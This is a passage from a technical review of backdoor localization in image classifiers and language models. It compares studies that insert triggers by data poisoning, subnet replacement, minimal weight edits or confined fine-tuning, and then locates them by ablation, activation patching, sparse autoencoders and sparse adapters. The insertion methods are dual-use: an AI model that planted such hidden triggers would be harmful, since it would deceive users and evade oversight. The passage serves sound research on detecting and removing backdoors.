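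Iwahana and colleagues also score localizers by overlap, but they define the correct neurons after training, as those whose output the trigger changes most. Under that definition, a pruning defence called RNP found many of the top neurons on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but few on Tiny ImageNet. A weakness of choosing the neurons in advance is that some of them may contribute little to the backdoor. Weighting by contribution only partly corrects for this, because those neurons still enlarge the set that a localizer has to match.

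### Isolated paths are easier for some methods

The ranking of the localizers also depends on how the backdoor was inserted. On ResNet-18 with one or two planted neurons per layer, SLICER and deepmufl nearly failed against BadNets. Against subnet replacement, SLICER's overlap was 29.64 points higher than against BadNets and deepmufl's was 6.83 points higher, while adversarial neuron pruning's was 21.9 points lower, averaged over the four sizes.

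Xiao and colleagues attribute SLICER's gain to subnet replacement isolating the planted neurons from clean predictions. SLICER looks for neurons that contribute little to clean predictions, and the attack creates such neurons. Someone who tested SLICER only on inserted paths could conclude that backdoors are in neurons that ordinary images don't need, when the attacker had disconnected those neurons.

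Fine-tuned neurons keep their connections to the rest of the network, and the backdoor depends on those connections. Xiao and colleagues masked every neuron outside the planted set, the reverse of the usual ablation. On traffic signs, this lowered the attack success rate of the three poisoning attacks by 71 points on average. Clean accuracy fell by 91 points, so they attribute the drop in attack success to the network losing its ability to recognize images. That explanation is likely, but the result also means that the planted neurons can't run the backdoor without the rest of the network, unlike a path written by subnet replacement. So even when training is allowed to change only a few neurons, the backdoor relies on features the network already had.

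In their one experiment on a language model, they also chose the neurons without learning, picking 10% at random in each attention layer of ChatGLM, which has 6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned those neurons on film reviews so that the word "cf" made the model label a review negative. The backdoor succeeded 99.7% of the time. The neurons that fine-pruning found in the last attention layer had a 0.26% overlap with the chosen ones, and pruning them left the success rate at 99.63%.

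### Removing a backdoor without finding it

After locating suspicious neurons, a defender can prune them or retrain only those neurons on clean data. On CIFAR-10, averaged over the six localizers, pruning lowered the attack success rate by 39.54 points and clean accuracy by 15.29. Retraining for ten passes through 5% of the clean training data lowered the success rate by 41.45 points and accuracy by 10.47. Retraining lowered the success rate by 90 points when channel-Lipschitz pruning located the neurons, by 86 with adversarial neuron pruning, and by between 2 and 35 with the other four localizers.

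Xiao and colleagues also applied both repairs to the planted neurons themselves, simulating a perfect localizer. The table compares these results with those from retraining based on channel-Lipschitz pruning. All figures except the overlap are in percentage points.

| Planted size | Pruning planted neurons: fall in attack success | Pruning planted neurons: accuracy lost | Retraining planted neurons: fall in attack success | Retraining channel-Lipschitz choice: fall in attack success | Overlap of that choice |
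|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two neurons | 95.3 | 0.0 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 81.8% |
| 5% | 83.9 | 13.4 | 94.7 | 93.3 | 39.1% |
| 10% | 90.9 | 24.2 | 94.8 | 92.1 | 27.5% |
| 20% | 94.8 | 45.8 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 18.8% |

Retraining the neurons chosen by channel-Lipschitz worked almost as well as retraining the true backdoor neurons, even at sizes where the two sets overlapped little. None of these retraining runs reduced accuracy. A backdoor can therefore disappear after a repair that mostly changed the wrong neurons, presumably because the retrained neurons learn to counteract the planted ones. Because the true locations were known here, the results show that a successful repair doesn't confirm that the defence found the backdoor, although many papers treat it as confirmation.

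Pruning can also disable a backdoor when a method has found only part of it, which makes the method look more accurate than it is. In VGG-13 with one or two planted neurons per layer, Neural Cleanse had an overlap of only 21% with the planted neurons, because it looks at a single layer. Pruning the neurons it found lowered the attack success rate by 84.8 points, while retraining the same neurons lowered it by 1.6. The backdoor passes through every layer, so removing the planted neurons in one layer breaks it but leaves the rest of the path in the network. Xiao and colleagues point out that what remains could still be a threat if someone reuses those layers in another model.

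### The models that didn't qualify

Xiao and colleagues kept a model only if masking the planted neurons lowered its attack success rate by more than 50 percentage points (a necessity score above 0.5).

| Dataset | Candidates | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 880 | 621 (71%) | 259 |
| German traffic signs | 880 | 577 (66%) | 303 |
| CIFAR-100 | 880 | 456 (52%) | 424 |

The rule makes sense for a test set, which needs right answers, but it also means that models were selected partly for being localized. Xiao and colleagues report that masking the planted neurons lowered attack success by 88.79 points on average, and conclude that those neurons are mainly responsible for the backdoor. The rule had already excluded any model with a fall of less than 50 points. The average is still somewhat informative because it is well above that cut-off, but it can't show how often confined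 training produces a backdoor that depends on the chosen neurons. The best figure for that is the share of candidates that passed, 63% overall.

The rule also sets no condition on clean accuracy. Pruning the planted neurons at the 20% size lowered accuracy by 46 points, so part of the fall in attack success may come from the network no longer classifying anything well. The models with one or two planted neurons per layer don't have this problem. For the larger sizes, the retraining results are better evidence, because retraining the planted neurons removed the backdoor and left accuracy intact.

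The simplest possible explanation for the 986 failed candidates is that the backdoor never took hold. A network whose attack success rate was 40% before masking, for example, can't lose 50 points. This would be more likely where the chosen neurons were few or useless, or where the network had little spare capacity. Xiao and colleagues attribute the low share on CIFAR-100 to its hundred classes, which leave fewer redundant neurons.

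Another possibility is that the attack worked through the output layer, which training could also change in the three poisoning attacks. Hong and colleagues found that the frozen neurons already react slightly to almost any pattern, and the output layer could learn to treat those reactions as a sign of the target class. Frozen neurons can carry the backdoor only in this way, because training couldn't alter them. Masking the planted neurons would then make little difference.

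Masking can also distort the measured attack success rate. A network that has lost a fifth of its neurons may put most images into one class, and if that is the target class, the rate stays high. This could affect subnet replacement as well as the poisoning attacks. The output layer can't explain why a subnet-replacement model was discarded, because the detector is trained separately, so apart from such distortions the insertion must have failed.

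Failed insertions would show only that some neurons are poor places to put a backdoor, whereas a backdoor in the output layer would be a finding about learning, since training put it there even though it could have used the planted neurons. Xiao and colleagues introduced the rule because they worried that some chosen neurons would have little to do with a working backdoor, and they set the cut-off at 0.5 because masking tended to have either a large effect or a small one. Both reasons fit a backdoor in the output layer, but a failed insertion would also give a small effect. The published averages cover the models that passed, so deciding between the explanations would take the attack success rates of the rest before masking. A control in which only the output layer trains would also help.

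The *Database Organization* page on BDefects4NN's website lists what is stored for each kept model: the network, the list of planted neurons, their contribution weights and the triggered test images. The folder names seem to record the size of each block and its place in the ranking. With the full set of about 100 GB, a researcher could see which blocks are missing, and so whether failures cluster among the neurons that matter most for ordinary images. When the page was written, only the CIFAR-10 test data and the ResNet-18 models backdoored with BadNets on CIFAR-10 were public.

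### The smallest number of changed weights

The output layer can carry a backdoor by itself, as it did in Choudhary and colleagues' attack, and a study of backdoors in computer hardware shows how few changes this takes. In Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, the backdoor had to fit into the small memory of a chip that runs neural networks, so the aim was to change as few weights as possible. They froze every layer except the last, tuned the trigger so that it strongly activated one neuron feeding that layer, and looked for a change $\delta$ to the last layer's weights that solves

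$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}}(\theta^0 + \delta) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{trig}}(\theta^0 + \delta) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_p$$

The last term penalizes changes to the weights. With $p=0$ it counts the changed weights, with $p=1$ it adds up the sizes of the changes, and with $p=2$ it grows with their squares, which penalizes large changes most. After training, Warnecke and colleagues applied the changes to the clean network one at a time, from largest to smallest, and counted how many it took to reach a 90% attack success rate.

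The table gives the counts for a VGG-16 that classifies German traffic signs. It compares the attack with an earlier one that also targets one neuron but has no penalty.

| Trigger, share of the image | No penalty | $p=2$ | $p=1$ | $p=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,339 | 813 | 617 | 139 |
| 2.25% | 1,092 | 202 | 80 | 13 |
| 4% | 87 | 74 | 63 | 3 |
| 6.25% | 60 | 12 | 7 | 2 |

The penalized backdoors lowered accuracy by at most 1.15 points, compared with up to 1.84 for the unpenalized ones. Most of the changed weights led into the target class. The results also held in a face-recognition network with more than 10 million weights in its last layer. There, changing five weights was enough with $p=1$, compared with 180 without a penalty.

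For the 2.25% trigger, training without a penalty changed 84 times as many weights as the backdoor needed. The ordinary objective doesn't reward leaving a weight alone, so the optimizer adjusts every weight that helps even a little. So when a backdoor is concentrated in a few weights, that isn't because training found the smallest possible one. Garg and colleagues limited how far any weight could move, which forced small changes spread across many weights, and their backdoors also worked. A backdoor can evidently be made with anything from a dozen large changes to a small change in every weight, and the training objective determines which one appears.

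The count also depended heavily on trigger size. Without any penalty, it fell from 1,339 to 60 as the trigger grew from 1% to 6.25% of the image, because a larger trigger can activate the target neuron more strongly, which leaves less for the last layer to do. This agrees with the shortcut explanation, in which a stronger signal needs less of the network. But Warnecke and colleagues designed their triggers to excite one neuron, so an untuned fixed patch would probably need more changes, or changes in earlier layers.

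As in Hong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks, the backdoor also depends on a part of the network that insertion did not change, in this case the neuron that the trigger excites. Ablating that neuron should stop the attack.

On the chip, Warnecke and colleagues settled for changing 30 weights, which gave an attack success rate of 78.15%. They describe this as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that figure matches the share of the last layer, which has about 44,000 parameters. The share of the whole network is below 0.001%, since VGG-16 has 14.7 million weights in its convolutional layers alone.

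The way a network is stored can also change how many weights the backdoor alters. Chips often round weights to 8-bit numbers, on a scale set by the largest and smallest values. The $p=0$ penalty produces a few very large changes, which shift the scale for every other weight in the layer. After rounding, the network whose backdoor needed 13 changed weights differed from the rounded original in 43,739 weights.

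## Language models that learned a trigger from poisoned text

Poisoned text can insert a backdoor in a language model much as poisoned images insert one in a classifier, but the network that learns it has different parts. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model has learned for that token, and each layer adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $l$ computes

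$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(h_l) + \mathrm{MLP}_l\big(h_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(h_l)\big)$$

The attention part has several heads, and each head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP layer is a small fully connected network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

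Every component can read what all earlier components have added to the residual stream, so the model can recognize a trigger in one layer and change its output many layers later. Studies have located trained backdoors in early MLP layers, in single attention heads, around the middle of the network, and in its last third.

### Early MLP layers in GPT-2

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, they inserted a three-word trigger and replaced a later sentence with a toxic one. They measured attack success as the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigned to the model's output. The backdoor was weak, with an average of 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it.

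They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its average. The table lists attack success after each ablation in the first eight layers. Ablating later layers had little effect.

| Layer | Attention ablated | MLP ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
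| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The result of ablating the first layer doesn't count as evidence, because the model stopped writing coherent text without that layer. The MLP layers that mattered most were 2, 3, 4 and 6, while ablating layer 5 made no difference. Ablating layers 2 and 3 together gave an attack success of 0.12, hardly lower than the 0.13 for layer 3 alone. If each layer contributed separately, removing both should have brought attack success close to zero. The two layers probably belong to the same path, and other components carry the rest of the backdoor.

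The evidence that these layers are sufficient for the backdoor is weaker. Lamparth and Reuel replaced MLP layers 2 and 3 of an ordinary GPT-2 Medium with linear maps, each built from two main directions in the layer's activity. Attack success rose from 0.00 to 0.03, and to 0.06 when they also altered the embeddings of the trigger words. A linear map this simple can't reproduce everything an MLP layer does, so the test may understate what these layers contribute.

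They also ran the experiment on three-layer toy transformers trained on lists of positive and negative words. Ablating any one of the three MLP layers removed the backdoor completely, but each layer is a large part of such a small network.

### Freezing layers during poisoning

Lamparth and Reuel also froze parts of GPT-2 Medium while training the rest on the poisoned text. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 lowered attack success from 0.29 to 0.14, which fits the ablation results. But freezing the MLP in layer 13 also gave 0.14, and freezing layer 16 or layer 22 gave 0.12, although none of those three layers had mattered in the ablations. Freezing layers 2 and 3 and the embeddings together gave 0.10.

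Freezing a layer doesn't show where the backdoor forms, because these results would then put it in layers 2, 13, 16 and 22 at once. Lamparth and Reuel's explanation is that freezing a layer changes the whole course of training, so the network may arrive at a different backdoor. Unlike ablation, which tests the backdoor that training produced, freezing tests how well training works without updating a layer. Their comparison gives one figure per setting, so part of the fall could be ordinary variation between training runs.

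Toy models trained with all the MLP layers frozen still formed a backdoor, but it took 50% longer to form and was 60% less effective. The backdoor therefore formed most easily in the MLP layers, but it could also form elsewhere.

Lamparth and Reuel limit their conclusions to fine-tuning on poisoned data and say that they don't apply to backdoors written directly into MLP weights.

### Triggers planted during pretraining

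Fine-tuning adds a backdoor to a model that can already write. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon models, which learned their triggers earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns language from a huge collection of text. These models have 1, 8 or 24 billion parameters and were built with harmless triggers for research. One sequence of three Latin words makes them switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

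To find the heads involved, Lasnier and colleagues gave a model 1,000 English passages followed by either the real trigger or a similar fake one. They copied the average output of one head from the runs with the real trigger into a run with a fake trigger, and measured how much more likely the first token $y$ of the French or German continuation became:

$$\Delta_k = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde x,\ a_k(\tilde x) \leftarrow \bar a_k\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde x)$$

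Here $\tilde x$ is the text with the fake trigger, $a_k(\tilde x)$ is the output of head $k$ on it, and $\bar a_k$ is that head's average output with the real trigger. This is a form of the denoising test that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. To find the heads that normally represent the output language, Lasnier and colleagues then repeated the test without a trigger, comparing French or German passages with English ones.

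Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten strongest heads from each test by dividing the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads in the two lists. Across models and languages, this ratio was 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Two random lists would give less than 0.01. The most strongly shared head also produced similar output in both situations, and different output for French and German. The researchers conclude that the triggers take over components that the model already uses for language.

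Another test, which copied a whole layer's activity at each word of the trigger, showed that the model first recognizes the phrase between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that the French trigger shares with ordinary French are much later, in layers 27 and 30. The backdoor therefore has an early part that recognizes the trigger and a late part that changes the language.

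The necessity test gave a mixed result. Ablating the shared heads made the German continuation much harder for the models to predict than ablating random heads did. For French, it had no significant effect in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default language for these models, which saw a lot of it in training. Another possibility is that other heads can also switch the language (an OR gate), so ablating the shared ones changes little.

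### Single attention heads

A stronger claim about heads comes from Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers, so that a short phrase made it begin its answers with an extra word. They then ablated one head at a time by making it spread its attention evenly. If the tokens are numbered from 1, the modified head gives token $j$ this weight when it processes token $i$:

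$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{i} \ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Lin and colleagues report that ablating a single attention head in a critical layer lowers attack success by 39.8% to 43.2% for the original trigger and by 38.2% to 60.2% for triggers they added later as part of a defence. The ablated head still passes on information, but its attention is no longer selective.

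The second range is narrow: ablating any head in the critical layer has about the same effect. This is a problem for the claim that particular heads carry the backdoor. If one head carried it, ablating that head should have a large effect, and ablating its neighbours almost none. Perhaps the backdoor needs all the heads, as in a large AND gate. Or perhaps disturbing any head in this layer disrupts the model enough that it omits the extra word. Clean accuracy after each ablation would help distinguish these explanations, but Lin and colleagues report only the fall in attack success.

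The critical layer was layer 18, somewhat past the middle of the network. After Lin and colleagues trained two more backdoors into the model, the critical layer for the original trigger moved to layer 4, where ablating one head lowered attack success by 93.6% on average.

They found a similar shift in a model that another team had backdoored by poisoning the human feedback used to train it. The backdoor made the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The table shows how much attack success fell after ablating one head, averaged over all the heads in a layer.

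| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding new backdoors | 28.4% | 97.0% | 22.3% | 18.9% | 97.0% |
| After | 92.8% | 22.1% | 84.7% | 96.0% | 19.5% |

General damage is a less likely explanation here, because Lin and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. A model that wrote nonsense would have kept a high score. The score fell because the model began to refuse again.

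These results show that later training can move a backdoor's causal location even when the trigger stays the same. But the later training included a loss term that pulled the new triggers' representations together in the final layer, so ordinary further training might not have moved the backdoor as far.

### A backdoor with no important heads

In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) found almost the opposite in a model that reasons without writing down its steps. The model, COCONUT, is a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. Before answering, it feeds its final internal state back in as input three times. Parekh's backdoor made it give a wrong answer to every triggered logic question.

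Ablating the most important head lowered attack success by only 3 percentage points, an effect of 0.03. The results for larger groups were:

| Heads ablated | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% |
| 1 | 97% | 98% |
| 3 | 92% | 92% |
| 5 | 91% | 91% |
| 8 | 73% | 79% |
| 10 | 63% | 70% |

Clean accuracy fell almost as fast as attack success, so these heads seem to matter for answering the questions even without the trigger. The experiment found no group of heads that served mainly the backdoor.

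Parekh contrasts the 0.03 with an effect of 0.90 for backdoors in ordinary language models, citing Yu and colleagues (2025). *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of that work, in which ablating about 3% of the heads lowered attack success by over 90% in the best case and the result varied between types of backdoor. In COCONUT, 3% would be four or five heads, and ablating five lowered attack success by 9 points. The fairer comparison is therefore 0.09 with 0.90, which is still a large contrast.

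The insertion method may partly explain how localized the backdoor is. Parekh's attack uses poisoned data, but it also directly optimizes the trigger word's embedding while training the rest of the model. The signal is therefore in the residual stream before the first layer, where every head can read it. No head has to combine several words to recognize the trigger, as it may have to for a phrase.

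Parekh also tracked the model's provisional answer through the 12 layers. The answers with and without the trigger were nearly the same until layer 8 on one set of questions and layer 10 on another, so the visible change was in the upper third. Yet a linear probe could perfectly distinguish triggered from ordinary questions after the first of the three passes.

### Why the studies disagree

The results differ in almost every respect:

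| Study | Model and training | Effect of the trigger | Test | Location found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | Toxic text | Ablating whole layers | MLP layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 of 24 |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Gaperon, pretrained | Change of language | Copying activity between runs | Recognition at 7.5–25% of depth, shared language heads |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Extra word | Ablating heads | Layer 18 of 28 |
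| Lin and colleagues | Model trained on poisoned feedback | Harmful answers | Ablating heads | Layers 5 and 11 |
| Parekh | COCONUT, with an optimized embedding | Wrong answers | Ablating heads | No important head, answer changes from layer 8 or 10 of 12 |

Much of the disagreement about depth comes from how it is measured. Recognizing a trigger and acting on it are separate steps, and Lasnier and colleagues found the first in early layers and the second in late layers of the same model. A probe for information about the trigger will tend to point to early layers. Reese and colleagues' probes, for example, stopped improving after the fourth of 32 layers. A method that tracks the model's provisional answer will point to late layers, because the answer changes there.

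The result also depends on which components a study ablates. Lin et al. and Parekh looked for important attention heads and didn't ablate MLP layers. Lamparth and Reuel ablated both attention and MLP layers, and ablating any attention layer other than the first left attack success at 0.23 or higher. They replaced all 16 heads of a layer at once, so backup heads in the same layer can't explain the small effect.

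Training must explain some of the rest, because in Lin and colleagues' experiment, further training moved the critical layer from 18 to 4 while the model, the trigger and the test stayed the same. When the trigger first appears in training could matter too. A model that learns a trigger while it is still learning French might be more likely to use the same heads for both. To test this, researchers would need to plant the same trigger in two copies of a model, one during pretraining and the other during fine-tuning.

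What the trigger does may also affect how localized the backdoor is. A backdoor that changes the output language can use heads that already control language, while one that adds a fixed word at the start of an answer may have no such heads to use. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors take over existing components in the same way. Model size seems to matter less, at least in the Gaperon family, where the shared heads and early recognition appeared at all three sizes.

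### Separating the trigger from the poisoned weights

Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one can reveal differences unrelated to the trigger, because training on poisoned text changes a model in many ways. Lasnier and colleagues raise this objection to a 2025 study by Baker and Babu-Saheer, which compared attention in clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found differences in the later layers. Lasnier's team avoided the problem by comparing real and fake triggers within one model.

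Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, instead compared two models on two inputs. A clean model and a poisoned one each receive an ordinary text and the same text with the trigger. In each of the four cases, the researchers take the logit of the attacker's label minus the logit of the correct one, a margin written $g$. With $C$ for clean, $P$ for poisoned and $T$ for triggered, $g^{PT}$ is the poisoned model's margin on triggered text, and $g^{CC}$ is the clean model's margin on ordinary text. The total change then splits into three parts:

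$$g^{PT} - g^{CC} = \underbrace{(g^{CT} - g^{CC})}_{\text{trigger}} + \underbrace{(g^{PC} - g^{CC})}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{(g^{PT} - g^{PC}) - (g^{CT} - g^{CC})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The trigger part is the effect of the phrase on a model that never learned it as a trigger. The weights part is the effect of poisoned training when the text doesn't contain the phrase. The interaction is the effect that appears only when a poisoned model reads the phrase.

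For example, take a backdoor that Zeng and colleagues put into Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, to misclassify news articles that contain a certain phrase. Suppose that the clean model's margin on ordinary text is −10, a figure chosen only for illustration. The changes they measured then give:

| | Ordinary text | Text with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | −10 | −9.5 |
| Poisoned model | −10 | 8.7 |

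The trigger alone adds 0.5 and the poisoned weights alone add nothing. The total change is 18.7, so the interaction between them is 18.2, or 97% of the total. The interaction was 86.6% of the total when the trigger was a rare word and 89.1% when it was a writing style.

A large interaction is close to the definition of a backdoor, because the backdoor should have no effect without its trigger and the trigger should have no effect in a clean model. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and use the decomposition to decide which part of the change needs to be explained by what happens inside the network.

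For that they use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, here 131,000 of them. If feature $i$ has activity $z_i$ and adds the vector $d_i$ to the residual stream, its contribution to the margin is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = z_i \,\big(d_i^\top (u_t - u_s)\big)$$

where $u_t$ and $u_s$ are the vectors that the model uses to score the attacker's label and the correct label. Zeng and colleagues took the 60 features whose contributions changed most and sorted them by their activity in the four cases. They did this for two ways of poisoning the data. In a dirty-label attack, the triggered examples carry the wrong label, and in a clean-label attack, such as LC or Narcissus on images, every label is correct. The ranges cover the three kinds of trigger.

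| Type of feature | When it is active | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Strongly, only in the poisoned model with the trigger | 27–35 | 10–16 |
| Suppressed | In the other three cases, but hardly at all when the backdoor runs | 9–19 | 6–14 |
| Weight-modified | More in the poisoned model, with or without the trigger | 1–9 | 8–18 |
| Mixed | Any other pattern | 9–13 | 23–26 |

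How the poisoned examples were labelled mattered more than the kind of trigger. Dirty-label backdoors relied mostly on features that were otherwise nearly inactive, while clean-label backdoors relied more on features that were also active on ordinary text. Two existing defences reduced the average success rate of dirty-label attacks on Llama-3.1-8B to about 16% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%, and another defence did the reverse.

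However, a feature is labeled "mixed" whenever it meets none of the other three rules. An interaction feature must be more than twice as active with the backdoor as in any other case, so a feature that was only 80% more active would count as mixed. The clean-label backdoors may therefore use weaker interaction features as well as shared ones.

Zeng and colleagues tested the causal role of sparse features by holding suspicious ones at the values they have in the original pretrained model. In the Gemma news classifiers, this reduced attack success from at least 94.6% to between 1.1% and 3.9%, with clean accuracy at most 1.8 points below that of a model without a backdoor. But they chose these features by how unusual their activity was, without using the 60 they had sorted into four types. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the backdoor depends on features someone can find than that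 the four types are right.

### One backdoor trained through one layer, nine layers or all of them

Masiak and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of location. They trained the same backdoor into the same models several times, changing only which layers could learn it. They used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and two sizes of Qwen2.5 with 28 layers each.

The training set had 10,000 ordinary instructions with answers, each marked with a harmless tag. It also had copies of 500 of these instructions, marked instead with a second tag that served as the trigger. The answer to each copy was a hateful sentence repeated many times. The model had to learn to follow instructions and to respond to the trigger at the same time.

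The method builds on LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter. For an input $x$, the adapter computes $r$ numbers called latents and turns them into a change in the output:

$$z = Ax, \qquad \Delta W x = \tfrac{\alpha}{r}\, B z$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the trained matrices and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. In TopKLoRA, the version that Masiak and colleagues developed, negative latents become zero and only the $k$ largest remain:

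$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)\big)$$

For Gemma, $r$ is 64 and $k$ is 8, so each adapter uses at most 8 of its 64 latents per token. Each layer has seven adapters across its attention and MLP parts.

The adapters were in a single layer about three-quarters of the way through the model, a band of nine layers from about 60% to 92% of its depth, or all the layers. In every case, the model gave the triggered answer on at least 94% of 1,000 test prompts with the trigger and on at most five of 1,000 without it. Each setting was trained five times with different random seeds, which makes the results more reliable than most in this area.

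An adapter in layer 19 alone can learn the whole backdoor in Gemma while layers 0 to 18 keep their original weights. This is consistent with Lamparth and Reuel's finding that a backdoor in GPT-2 needs working early MLP layers, whether or not poisoning changed them. An adapter in a late layer can use the original early layers to recognize the tag.

### How large the circuits were

To find the backdoor within the adapters, Masiak and colleagues ranked the latents by how much they contributed to the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts. Then they tested longer and longer lists from the top of the ranking. A list counts as a circuit if it passes two tests:

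1. With the listed latents ablated, the backdoor doesn't appear on any of 1,000 triggered prompts.
2. With every other latent ablated, the attack success rate stays within two standard errors of the full model's rate.

These are the necessity and sufficiency tests, with strict thresholds. Masiak and colleagues ran the same procedure on ordinary LoRA adapters with the same number of latents. The table gives the median circuit size in latents over five runs, calculated from the percentages they report, with the share of the adapter in brackets. The last two columns give the share of the instruction-following learned in fine-tuning that remained after they ablated the circuit, where 1 means no loss and 0 means a return to the level before fine-tuning.

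| Model and layers trained | Circuit, TopKLoRA | Circuit, ordinary LoRA | Instructions kept, TopKLoRA | Instructions kept, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer | 100 (22.3%) | 400 (89.3%) | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine layers | 300 (7.4%) | 2,800 (69.4%) | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 400 (3.4%) | 4,800 (41.2%) | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 200 (68.0%) | 285 (96.9%) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
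| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 600 (22.7%) | 2,400 (90.7%) | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 800 (9.7%) | 4,800 (58.3%) | 1.02 | 1.04 |

As the adapters covered more layers, the circuit became a smaller share of them but contained more latents. In Gemma, it grew from 100 latents in one layer to 400 across all layers. The backdoor used more latents when more were available, even though 100 had been enough. Masiak and colleagues report the size of the circuits but not their distribution over layers, so the experiment can't show at which depth training tends to place the backdoor when every layer is available.

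In the two smaller models, ablating a single-layer circuit removed most of the instruction-following along with the backdoor, because both had to fit in one layer and shared latents. With nine or more layers, TopKLoRA separated them well enough that the ablated models scored almost the same as models never trained on poisoned data. In Qwen2.5-7B, even the single-layer versions kept their instruction-following, perhaps because the model is larger and each adapter had 100 latents.

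### Sparse training and sparse circuits

With the same data, layers and number of latents, backdoor circuits were up to twelve times larger in ordinary LoRA adapters than in TopKLoRA adapters. Ablating a random set of latents as large as the circuit usually left the backdoor intact in TopKLoRA models, but it removed the backdoor in most ordinary LoRA models because the sets were so large. The localization in TopKLoRA models therefore came at least partly from the training method used to insert the backdoor, which a researcher who saw only those models could miss.

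Part of the gap may come from how one counts latents. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

so an ordinary adapter can mix its latents in any way without changing what the model does. Suppose the backdoor uses only one direction in an adapter. After a suitable mixing, that direction would be spread over all 64 latents, and ablating any one of them would remove only a small part of it. The circuit would look large even though the weights and the behaviour were the same. Masiak and colleagues point out that this makes individual LoRA latents hard to interpret. TopKLoRA doesn't have the problem, because setting negative values to zero fixes which latents are which.

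One of their earlier experiments fits this explanation. They set $k$ to 64 in the nine-layer Gemma models, which made the limit on active latents irrelevant and left only the rule about negative values. They found a circuit in two of three runs, and these circuits took up 7.5% and 19.9% of the adapter, compared with a median of 69.4% for ordinary LoRA. The comparison is rough because the search procedure changed between the two experiments. Still, much of the advantage seems to come from fixed latents rather than from allowing only a few to be active.

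The circuits aren't unique, either. When Masiak and colleagues searched the single-layer Gemma adapters in random order, the median circuit grew from 22% to 61% of the adapter. Different search orders kept sets of latents that overlapped by only 7% to 23%, with three to nine latents common to all of them. Every set passed the tests. Each reported size is therefore an upper limit that depends on the search.

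They also ablate only the parts added to the original model, so their circuits show which of those parts the backdoor needs but leave out any original heads it relies on. Lasnier and colleagues looked at all the heads, which is one reason they found a backdoor that shares components with ordinary language, while Masiak and colleagues found one that can be removed cleanly.

### Sending the poisoned examples to chosen latents

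Masiak and colleagues also tested their search on backdoors whose location they had chosen. They trained the nine-layer Gemma adapters with gradient routing, which let the 500 poisoned examples change only the first few latents of each adapter, while ordinary examples could change them all. Xiao and colleagues similarly confined poisoned training to chosen neurons in image classifiers.

| Latents per adapter open to poisoned examples | Share of all latents | Median share of the circuit inside the chosen latents |
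|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 98% |
| 4 | 6.2% | 80% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 39% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 42% |

In models trained without routing, only 11% of the circuit was in the first eight latents of each adapter, about what we would expect by chance. Ablating the chosen latents removed the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts at every width. Xiao and colleagues had to discard more than a third of their models, perhaps partly because their poisoned examples could also train the output layer, which they could not do in the language models.

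With only one or two latents per adapter, most of the circuit was in latents that ordinary instructions had trained and the poisoned examples had never changed. However, in all eleven models that Masiak and colleagues analysed, other circuits made up only of chosen latents also passed both tests. The backdoor could therefore also run without the latents that the poisoned examples had left unchanged.

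## Language models backdoored by model editing

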